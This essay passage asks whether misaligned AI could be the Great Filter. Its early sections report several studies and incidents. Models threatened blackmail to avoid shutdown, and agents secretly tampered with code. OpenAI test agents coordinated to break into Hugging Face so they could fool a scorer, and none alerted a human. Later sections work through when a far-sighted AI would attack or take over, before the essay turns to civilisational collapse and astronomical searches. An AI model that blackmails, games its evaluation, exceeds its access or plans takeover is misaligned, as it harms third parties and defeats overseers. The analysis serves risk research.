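In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training, whereas the tests above each examine finished models. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 copies of the model that its developers had saved during training and published. The prompts described situations that might tempt a model to deceive people, avoid shutdown or copy itself. Another AI judged whether each answer showed that kind of behaviour.

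After training on example answers, the rate was 25.0 per cent. It rose to 38.2 per cent after training on judgements of which of two answers was better. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in maths and programming. The rate reached 46.1 per cent early in that stage but fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent before the last two stages to 22.4 per cent after them.

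Training a model to succeed at tasks does not always make it more inclined to seek power. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that acquiring money or avoiding shutdown does not help a model solve a maths problem. Training on long projects, where resources do help, could have a different effect.

The exact figures are also open to doubt. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers cut off answers at a fixed length, so if the later copies reasoned for longer, some may have run out of space before they reached a plan. The scores also cover only the model's written answers and don't measure its actions.

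Developers can also train directly against a particular behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a simulated company where an executive planned to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair. Chin reports that later training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and that recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic has since found other problems in different tests, such as models secretly tampering with code. Chin concludes that the same underlying motive has reappeared in another form, but the blackmail and the tampering could have separate causes.

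### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent.

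The first explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers. METR found that many of the agents already had the right answers and wanted to hide how they had got them. A mistake in the test had made their tasks impossible to solve properly, and although they soon found another way to produce the answers, they wrongly thought OpenAI's automatic scorer would check their method. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

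METR used an AI system to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive of about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

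This attack is the strongest evidence so far that AI systems will use methods nobody has permitted when those methods are useful. The target was a real company, and no researcher had set up the situation to tempt the agents. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

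The incident also gives some support to the claim about power beyond the task. Taking a test doesn't require access to another company's servers, and two thirds of the agents in METR's sample had an interest in access beyond the scorer. But this interest seems to have been mostly for the sake of the test, and a few agents showed some restraint. One held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. After Hugging Face shut them out, some agents that were still running simply noted that their access had stopped working. Others went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems, but METR's investigation did not cover this.

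Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin or end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. This is not what we would expect from Bostrom's list, which includes self-preservation. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little to lose if its task was hopeless, and one agent reasoned that its sacrifice was "rational" on those grounds. Others said they wanted to help their peers. The sacrifices make more sense if we treat the group as the agent, because they served an aim that most of its members shared.

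This shared aim also matters for estimates of risk, because the agents' choices were clearly not independent. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. A low average rate of misbehaviour could therefore come from many days without misbehaviour and one on which hundreds of agents misbehave together.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She judges that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control of the company's work. One reader suggested a simpler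 description, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that sending messages and hiding information were useful ways to do it.

The reader's description is compatible with Cotra's fears, because the instrumental convergence thesis has always been about systems that try hard to achieve a goal. The important question is what the agents would have done after getting a passing score. If they cared only about the test, they would have had no further use for Hugging Face. Nobody found out, because a large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

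### Why low rates in tests do not settle the question

The rates of 1 to 5 per cent are averages over mostly easy conditions, so they are less reassuring than they look. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the approved procedure raised the rate from about 2 to 18 per cent. In *SysAdmin*, models sought power about nine times as often on tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps as on tasks that took five or fewer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faced a naturally occurring version of the blocked condition, since many of them had no honest way to succeed. As systems become more capable, people will give them harder and longer tasks, some of which will turn out to be impossible.

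GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out rare shortcuts. Even if the runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent. A rate of one in a thousand would produce about a thousand shortcuts in a million tasks.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of such recognition in their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

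A deeper problem is that the tests offer so little power. Tarsney's argument suggests that an agent may have no reason to seek control until it has a realistic chance of getting it. A model that would take control of a company only if it was sure to succeed might leave another team's 500 credits alone, and so might a model that would never want control. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about what either model would do with a much better opportunity. Azarm and colleagues suspect that even their runs of ten tasks were too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and recommend tests that last days or weeks.

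These results don't show that more capable systems will be worse. In *Instrumental Choices*, two of the leading models of the time misbehaved least often, and Migliarini and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its bias. A more capable model may find an honest solution where a weaker one would cheat, and may better understand what its users would object to. The rates rose and then fell during OLMo's training, so we can't assume that either trend will continue.

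Whether AI systems would seek power without limit remains almost untested. Every task in these studies had an end, such as a finished report or a passing score, and the agents had a fixed amount of time or computation. To test this, researchers would need to give an agent a goal for which more is always better, a long time to pursue it and growing opportunities to gain power, which would be hard to do safely.

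The evidence does suggest that an AI can go to extreme lengths for a small, temporary goal. The agents at Hugging Face did serious damage for the sake of a test that would soon be over, so they are more like the impatient AI, which has no interest in space, than like a paperclip maximiser.

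## Whether machines or people could carry on after a collapse

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, which depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who work in them. An AI that ruined its civilisation for an equally short-term goal would probably depend on the same things, and might soon stop working. That matters for the Great Filter because a catastrophe silences a planet permanently only if the planet's machines stop and any survivors never rebuild.

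### How long AI would last without people

If everyone on Earth died tonight and every machine were left intact, most of the electricity would soon fail because gas and coal power stations need a steady supply of fuel, as Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* points out. Nuclear reactors need cooling even after they shut down. According to Quartz, within one or two weeks of the last operator leaving, their backup generators would run out of fuel and reactors around the world would fail much as those at Fukushima did in 2011. Most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). Data centres often have their own generators, but these also need fuel, and the chips overheat when the cooling loses power.

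A few machines could run for much longer. National Geographic describes small local grids that combine solar and wind power with storage and automatic controls and need little human attention. A data centre on such a grid might keep working until its parts wore out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years. Even if only half of the remaining chips failed every six years, a million chips would fall to about a thousand after 60 years.

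Replacing the chips would be harder than powering them. Each step in making them relies on a few companies, often on different continents, and engineers learn much of the work from each other rather than from manuals. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the AI and robotics journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when machines could take over all this work. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the equipment and textbooks still there. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people.

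### How close machines are to managing alone

Cotra uses the same thought experiment to define self-sufficiency. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. The population would also have to prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they died, even AIs that knew how to do this work might not have enough robots to take over.

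No major industry is close to running without people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people, however slowly. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but it would produce nothing without workers. Cotra thinks that AI research may be near adequacy, but that making AI's hardware is further off. In her predictions for 2026, she gave a 2.5 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by the end of the year.

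Robots are the most obvious gap. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not yet very useful. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that one child-sized humanoid sells for about $13,500. Cotra and Binder think robots mainly lack good enough minds. Lee also doubts their hands, batteries and especially durability, since a human body can work for decades while a prototype may need repairs after a few days. AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming is good evidence that robots' minds will improve, but much weaker evidence that their joints and motors will.

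Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, asked language models to rate the difficulty of 21 necessary technologies, and the ratings suggested that AI without human help might need more than a century, given the technology of the time. But this estimate relies on impressionistic ratings from 2024 language models, and companies are giving AI a great deal of help.

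There are strong financial reasons to replace human labour with robots. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder calculated, from American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, that an economy in which robots did all the work would double its output roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods. Reaching that growth rate would take longer, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder estimates that once AI could do people's cognitive work, robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, while electricity generation would take about four years to double.

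A machine economy could grow enormous this way and still depend on people, in which case it would not outlast the civilisation that built it. Binder points out that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But if those workers died, the whole economy might stop. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. A mine in Chile, for example, might still need a few people on site.

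The first AI industry in space also depends on factories on Earth. Ivliev describes Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026, with about 80 per cent of its output intended for orbit. In June SpaceX presented a data-centre satellite and planned to apply for permission to launch up to a million of them. A satellite runs on sunlight and doesn't need a grid, but as long as replacements come from Earth, the fleet can't outlast the factories there by much.

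### Why a far-sighted AI would wait

As long as AI depends on people in this way, an AI that killed them all would also destroy itself. AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would therefore have to secure its own supply chain first. Reading about chipmaking would not be enough, because the AI would be risking its future on a process it had never run in full. AI Impacts adds that people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacturing more easily than one lying about its intentions.

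That warning might be less useful than it sounds. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as fast as they can, so an AI might get all the practice it needed just by waiting and doing what its owners asked.

An AI that waits until it is self-sufficient before destroying its civilisation will outlast its makers. It could then take as long as it needed to develop space travel, and it would spread if its goals gave it a use for distant resources. The AI that is best at planning a civilisation's destruction is therefore a poor explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

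Automated weapons fit the lack of any sign of alien civilisations much better. A system that launches missiles in response to a false alarm will do so even if nobody will be left to repair the power grid, and a very impatient AI would give little weight to its own long-term survival. Either could bring down the civilisation that keeps it running and then stop working within days or years. In general, destroyers that plan less far ahead fit the evidence better.

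AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but notes that such an AI also has less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. This makes a deliberate attack by such an AI less likely, but doesn't reduce the chance of an accidental war.

### When a planner can't wait

Even a far-sighted AI might have to act early if its makers were about to shut it down or a rival AI was about to overtake it. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of defeating humanity today and, if it wins, only a 4 per cent chance of keeping itself running afterwards. Attacking today then gives it a 2 per cent chance of being able to pursue its goal. It should wait if waiting gives it a 24 per cent chance, but attack if its makers will certainly delete it tomorrow, since waiting would then give it no chance.

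So the timing argument does not show that far-sighted AI is harmless until it is self-sufficient. But these desperate attacks would be a weak filter. In the example, 4 per cent of the AIs that won would survive, so a million civilisations destroyed this way would leave 40,000 AIs that could develop space travel. A far-sighted AI would also choose its method of attack to improve its chance of surviving.

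An AI that took over early might not kill people at all. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since it could take billions of years to carry out its plans. It could keep human technicians at work until it had robots to replace them. An early takeover would end in permanent silence only if it went badly wrong for both sides, for instance by turning into a war that destroyed the industry the AI had meant to capture.

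### When the collapse comes too late

A civilisation could also leave self-sufficient machines behind by accident. Cotra imagines a plague that kills everyone in early 2036, when AI no longer depends on people, and thinks that AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries afterwards.

A disaster such as a plague or war can therefore silence a planet only if it comes before machines become self-sufficient. Sotos's model, in which civilisations face a constant yearly risk, suggests that most would not collapse that early. Suppose the dangerous period begins when AI greatly raises the risk of collapse and ends when machines become self-sufficient. It might last 10 years if Cotra is right, or 50 if Lee is. If AI makes ten times as many people capable of ending civilisation, Sotos's figures give a median lifetime of 70 years. Only about 9 per cent of civilisations would then collapse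 within 10 years, and 39 per cent within 50. The rest would last long enough to build machines that could carry on without them.

To stop 999 civilisations in a thousand within 50 years, the risk would have to be high enough that half of the remaining ones collapsed every five years. Even a filter that strong would be weak compared with the whole Great Filter. A slower disaster could still be a filter if machines hardly ever became self-sufficient, or if they did but almost never left their planets.

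### Dougan's abandoned tools

Dougan describes a slower disaster than any of these. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most of the world, and Dougan proposes that every technological species eventually has too few children to sustain itself. If women average 1.35 children in the long run, Dougan's model gives a world population of about 10 million in the mid-2500s and about 10,000 around the year 3000. With an average of 0.6, the population falls to 10,000 in 2434.

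Machines would take over more and more work as the population shrank, but Dougan expects them to remain tools and to stop running when their users are gone. Dougan argues that conscious machines would be colonising the galaxy, and we see none, so machines probably don't become conscious.

The weak point is the assumption that machines must be conscious to spread. Hanson's crabgrass spreads without being conscious, and so do bacteria. A factory that builds copies of itself needs materials, energy and working instructions, whether or not it feels anything. We may see no machines in the sky because nobody has built such a factory, or because there was hardly anybody to build one, so we can't infer much about consciousness from their absence.

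Dougan is right that some machines, such as chatbots that only answer questions, would stop once nobody was left to use them. But people also give machines standing orders, such as keeping a power station running or expanding a business, and these would still apply after everyone had died. Dougan's timetable also makes it more likely that machines would carry on, because a species that dwindles over 400 to 1,000 years and needs machines to replace its missing workers has both the time and a strong motive to make those machines self-sufficient.

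A few exceptions would also be enough to prevent the extinction. A community of 10,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would number about 1.4 million after 500 years and 200 million after 1,000. For Dougan to be right, nearly every such community, on nearly every inhabited planet, would have to adopt its neighbours' habits.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Rash AIs that destroy their civilisations best explain why the machines are silent, but they probably wouldn't kill everyone, which also weakens them as an explanation for the silent sky. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer concludes that the AI would have to be able to operate without people, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.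 An AI that stopped working when the power grid failed couldn't find and kill the remaining people.

A collapse would probably leave many survivors. Vermeer's team thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought two routes to extinction were possible. One was a combination of engineered pathogens, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. The other was a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer thinks neither could happen by accident.

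Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as irreversible if the survivors permanently lose the ability to build a viable future, even if the species lives on. They add that recovery doesn't have to restore today's institutions or technologies. For the Great Filter, recovery specifically requires that the survivors' descendants eventually be able to leave the planet, by whatever technology.

80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports an estimate by Luisa Rodriguez that humanity would be about 90 to 97 per cent likely to recover eventually from a nuclear war and nuclear winter that killed between 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. One reason is that the survivors would live in many separate groups, some in better places than others, so a few groups might survive even if most died out.

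No one has seen a global industrial civilisation collapse, so these figures are informed guesses. But they would have to be badly wrong for a single collapse to be a filter. Even if the chance of permanent failure were 10 per cent, nine civilisations in ten would recover. According to *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), even gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of radiation from some dying stars, are probably not deadly enough to be the filter.

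Repeated collapses could have a greater effect than a single one. If a civilisation had a 90 per cent chance of recovering each time, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of recovering from 44 collapses in a row. At 97 per cent, it would take about 150 collapses to bring the chance that low. This calculation assumes that the civilisation never gets off the planet between collapses and that each recovery is as easy as the last. Later recoveries might be harder if earlier generations had used up the richest ores and the most accessible fuel.

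Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, model that kind of decline. The civilisation in their model uses up its resources at a steady rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a time, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. They simulate ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years and find that civilisation is active for 38 to 100 per cent of the time, depending mostly on how fast it uses resources and what fraction it recovers after a collapse.

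In the harshest scenario, the civilisation survives and keeps recovering, but never far enough to build a spacecraft. Its original resources last 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for about a century, then restarts with a tenth of its original resources, which it uses up in 24 years. Each collapse also destroys four fifths of its technology, and 24 years is too short to rebuild it. Under the model's rules, the civilisation's technology soon stops rising above about a fifth of its starting level.

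Blanco and colleagues suggest that we may hear nothing from other civilisations because they are often dormant rather than rare. Like Garrett's use of the Drake equation, this could explain a lack of radio signals but not a lack of machines, which a civilisation could have launched in any of its active periods. A permanent trap like the one in the harshest scenario would explain both. But Blanco and colleagues chose their figures to match imagined futures rather than measuring them. We also cannot assume that a trap lasting 1,000 years would last for millions, because in that time forests regrow and some group might learn to live on sunlight and scrap metal.

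Dependence on AI could make recovery harder than Rodriguez's estimate suggests. If AI had been running the farms, factories and hospitals for several generations, few survivors would know how to run them, and much of the written knowledge might be on computers that no longer worked. A collapse may therefore be most dangerous while the machines still need people but people have forgotten how to live without them. Even then, a few communities that still farmed by hand could be enough to start again.

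## Whether an expanding AI would be visible, and how many civilisations it must explain

An AI could start expanding with only a few probes, if a few survivors are enough to restart a civilisation. The visibility objection assumes that we would see such an expansion, or that it would have reached Earth before we evolved. Unless that assumption is right, the lack of any sign of expansion is poor evidence about AI. If it is right, the strength of the objection depends on how many civilisations AI would have to stop, because the more there have been, the harder it is to believe that none of their AIs spread.

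### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and automate any task. A one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns, so they thought a self-copying machine could weigh as little as 30 grams. It would also need a rocket to slow down at its destination. With a fusion rocket, a probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would weigh about 15 tonnes.

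A Dyson sphere, here a swarm of separate solar collectors, powers the launch. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and build more collectors, which provide power for more mining. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four. About 760 million galaxies are within reach at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Launching two probes at each would take the swarm's whole output for six hours.

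The same launch would take about 11,400 years with a 500-tonne machine, the size of a cautious design from 1980. That is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their figures for dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the plan. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

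The same calculation, run backwards, gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. That number is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light. A filter therefore has to explain why nobody came from any of those galaxies or from our own.

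Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons why a civilisation might want to expand, but most of them apply only to a divided one. Some groups would want to settle the universe, others to escape, and a government might send probes ahead to stop them. An AI in sole control of its planet would have only two of the reasons, to survive local disasters and to claim other galaxies before a rival does.

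The plan also weakens Walton's argument that machines would evolve as they spread. If the home system sends probes directly to each galaxy, two or three generations of copies can reach nearly every star, which gives faster-spreading variants much less opportunity to take over. An AI could therefore keep its original aims across an enormous volume of space, and one of those aims might be to stay hidden. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would "only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so".

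### Searches for waste heat

An AI that uses a lot of energy is harder to hide because it gives off waste heat. A swarm of solar collectors that captured most of a star's light would typically be a few hundred degrees above absolute zero, and would give off about as much energy as the star, but as infrared radiation. The WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at wavelengths suitable for detecting this radiation.

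*Project Hephaistos* (2024) searched about five million stars for this kind of excess infrared and found seven candidates, all of them small, dim stars called M dwarfs. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggested that the infrared might come from dusty galaxies behind the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) examined older images of nine candidates, including some later additions. It found significant contamination in two, weaker signs of it in three, and no obvious sign in the other four.

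The James Webb Space Telescope has since observed two of those four. Given all these results, a later paper from the project, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), calls background galaxies the leading explanation for the original seven candidates and three more. Astronomers are making further observations to check this.

If one or two of these five million stars had genuine Dyson spheres, that would fit better with builders that stayed near home, or with an expansion that had only just begun, than with an AI trying to take every star it can reach.

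An AI that spread without limit would change the appearance of its whole galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) examined the reddest of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE can see as more than points. Ordinary dust complicates the search because, like energy collectors, it absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), some earlier limits applied only to galaxies in which collectors captured more than about 50 to 80 per cent of the light.

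That paper also describes Lacki's search of about three million galaxies, which found nothing. Lacki concluded that galaxy-wide civilisations effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But the search could detect only galaxies that were completely enclosed and very cold, so it could have missed a galaxy whose machines used a tenth of its starlight.

Astronomers can turn a null result like this into an upper limit. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the rule that if a search of N galaxies would have detected every case but finds none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below about 3/N. For three million galaxies, that is about one in a million, so completely enclosed galaxies are very rare, at least out to the distance of the search.

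### Expansion near the speed of light

An expansion can also go unseen because it is fast. If probes set out from a planet 100,000 light years away at half the speed of light, they arrive 100,000 years after the first light from their departure. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, they arrive only about 100 years after it.

To see how much this matters, consider all the expansions that began a given number of years ago, close enough for their light to have reached us. If they travel at speed v and started at random places, the share that we could see but that have not yet arrived is:

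1 − (v/c)<sup>3</sup>

Here c is the speed of light, and the formula ignores the expansion of the universe. The share is about 88 per cent at 0.5c, 27 per cent at 0.9c and 3 per cent at 0.99c. At 0.99c, nearly every AI that we could have seen would already be here.

If an expanding AI had reached Earth, we probably wouldn't exist, because it would have used the planet for something else before we evolved. We can therefore observe the sky only from a place that no such AI has reached, and if these AIs spread at almost the speed of light, we would usually see no sign of them. A reader of Lewis's *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argued on these grounds that the empty sky is only very weak evidence against expanding AIs being common.

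Another reader replied that this doesn't explain why we are here so late. If life were common and AIs usually spread, the first few AIs would have filled the space long ago, and hardly any new civilisations could have arisen since. Nearly all young civilisations with empty skies would therefore have lived much earlier than we do. The first reader agreed that most young civilisations should be early, but wondered whether we really are late.

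### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we are early. They assume that life must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is then roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. With six steps, their middle estimate, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

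This strongly favours long-lived planets. About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. So if nothing prevents later civilisations from arising, we are surprisingly early.

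Their explanation is that young civilisations like ours must appear before "grabby" civilisations fill the universe, because they can't arise in space that a grabby civilisation controls. A civilisation is grabby if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. It doesn't have to consist of living beings, so an AI that had replaced its makers would also count.

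The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our date as a typical one for an expansion to begin. They argue that this works even if we never begin one, just as you could judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you stayed on the ground. They estimate the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no expansions. A visible one would usually look much larger than the full Moon, so if expansions were slow, we would probably have noticed some. They conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and might meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

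If the model is right, it counters the argument that we are late. With six hard steps, only about one in 64 of the civilisations expected by now would have arisen in the first half of the universe's history. It would then be quite normal to live at a time like ours and see no sign of others.

But the model doesn't support the view that AI has destroyed many civilisations in our galaxy. Hanson and colleagues calculate that there must be more than about 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. Before we should expect one to be active now, the ratio must be above ten million to one, if a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. If most civilisations built an AI that went on to expand, there would be fewer quiet civilisations than grabby ones, and we would almost certainly be the first in the galaxy.

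Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out that other researchers have strongly challenged the hard-steps assumption, and offers a simpler model without it. Every galaxy has the same constant chance of starting an expansion, which then spreads at a fixed speed and prevents observers like us from arising wherever it goes. The share of galaxies taken over by now is:

f = 1 − e<sup>−X</sup>

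X is the average number of expansions that would have reached any given galaxy. Half the universe is full when X is about 0.7, and 99.9 per cent is full when X is about 6.9, so only ten times as many expansions are needed to fill almost all of it as to fill half. Kipping assumes that expansions could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. For expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started an expansion. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

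Ivliev objects that the grabby model assumes expansion is visible. Kipping's model does not assume this, but it does assume that observers can't arise in a galaxy once an expansion has reached it. An AI that sent small probes and left living planets alone would violate both assumptions.

### The chance of an empty sky

Suppose that n civilisations have reached our stage, close enough and long enough ago for us to notice if one of them had produced a lasting, visible expansion. If each had an independent chance q of doing so, the chance that none did is:

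(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If q is 1 per cent and there have been 1,000 civilisations, the chance of an empty sky is about one in 23,000. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of civilisations, and how small q must be for a 50 per cent chance of seeing nothing.

| Civilisations (n) | Chance of an empty sky if q is 1% | q that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 6.7% |
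| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 100 million | practically zero | 1 in 144 million |

The last row comes from Garrett's optimistic figures for the Drake equation, which imply 0.01 new civilisations a year in our galaxy, or 100 million over ten billion years at a constant rate. If AI destroyed them all and 99.99 per cent of the AIs stayed at home, 10,000 would still have spread. For AI to be the filter on these figures, AIs would have to stay at home or hide with far fewer exceptions than one in 10,000.

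The rate was probably not constant, because planets had to form and life had to evolve before civilisations could arise. But even counting only the ten million civilisations of the past billion years, q must be below about one in 14 million for an even chance.

Other galaxies make the requirement stricter. If they produced civilisations as often as Garrett's figures suggest ours did, a million galaxies would have produced about 100 trillion civilisations. In Kipping's model, one slow expansion among those 100 trillion would be enough to half fill the universe.

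If expansion is the usual outcome, an empty sky is unlikely even with a few civilisations. Suppose three quarters of all civilisations produce an AI that spreads visibly. The chance that none has done so is then under 2 per cent with three civilisations and about one in 1,000 with five.

The formula's weak point is that it treats each civilisation's outcome as independent, although they all share the same laws of physics. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that we have no idea whether anyone could build a probe that survives the journey and keeps making good copies. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody can. The chance of an empty sky is then at least 10 per cent, however many civilisations there have been. If there have been 1,000, and each would have had a 1 per cent chance of expanding if such probes were possible, seeing an empty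 sky should raise our confidence that they are impossible from 10 per cent to over 99.9 per cent.

If no probe can cross interstellar space, destructive AIs can't spread, but neither can civilisations that never had any trouble with AI. The obstacle would then be the filter whether AI is dangerous or harmless, and destructive AIs would be unnecessary as an explanation. Armstrong and Sandberg are sceptical that such an obstacle exists, because it would have to defeat every technology that any species ever invented.

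### If there is hardly anyone else

All of these problems for AI as the filter come from assuming that there have been many civilisations. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people expect too many because they multiply single best guesses and ignore how uncertain each guess is.

They illustrate this with nine conditions for intelligent life, each with a one in ten chance of being met. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilisations on average and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If the nine probabilities are instead unknown, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent. The average stays high because a few combinations of high probabilities would produce thousands of civilisations. In many other combinations,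 one or two very low probabilities leave hardly any.

Using ranges meant to reflect what scientists know, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on their assumptions.

If they are right, an empty sky is mainly evidence that civilisations are rare, not that AI destroys them. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody else has ever been within range and a 60 per cent chance that 1,000 civilisations have, each with a 1 per cent chance of expanding. If we then look and see nothing, the chance that nobody else has ever been within range rises to over 99.9 per cent.

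In the discussion of Lewis's post, the philosopher Carl Shulman argued that it would be much less surprising if fewer than one planet in 10<sup>100</sup> produced intelligent life than if fewer than one civilisation in 10<sup>100</sup> avoided destroying itself. We know so little about how life begins that it could be almost arbitrarily unlikely. We know more about wars and technology, and neither seems nearly that certain to destroy a civilisation.

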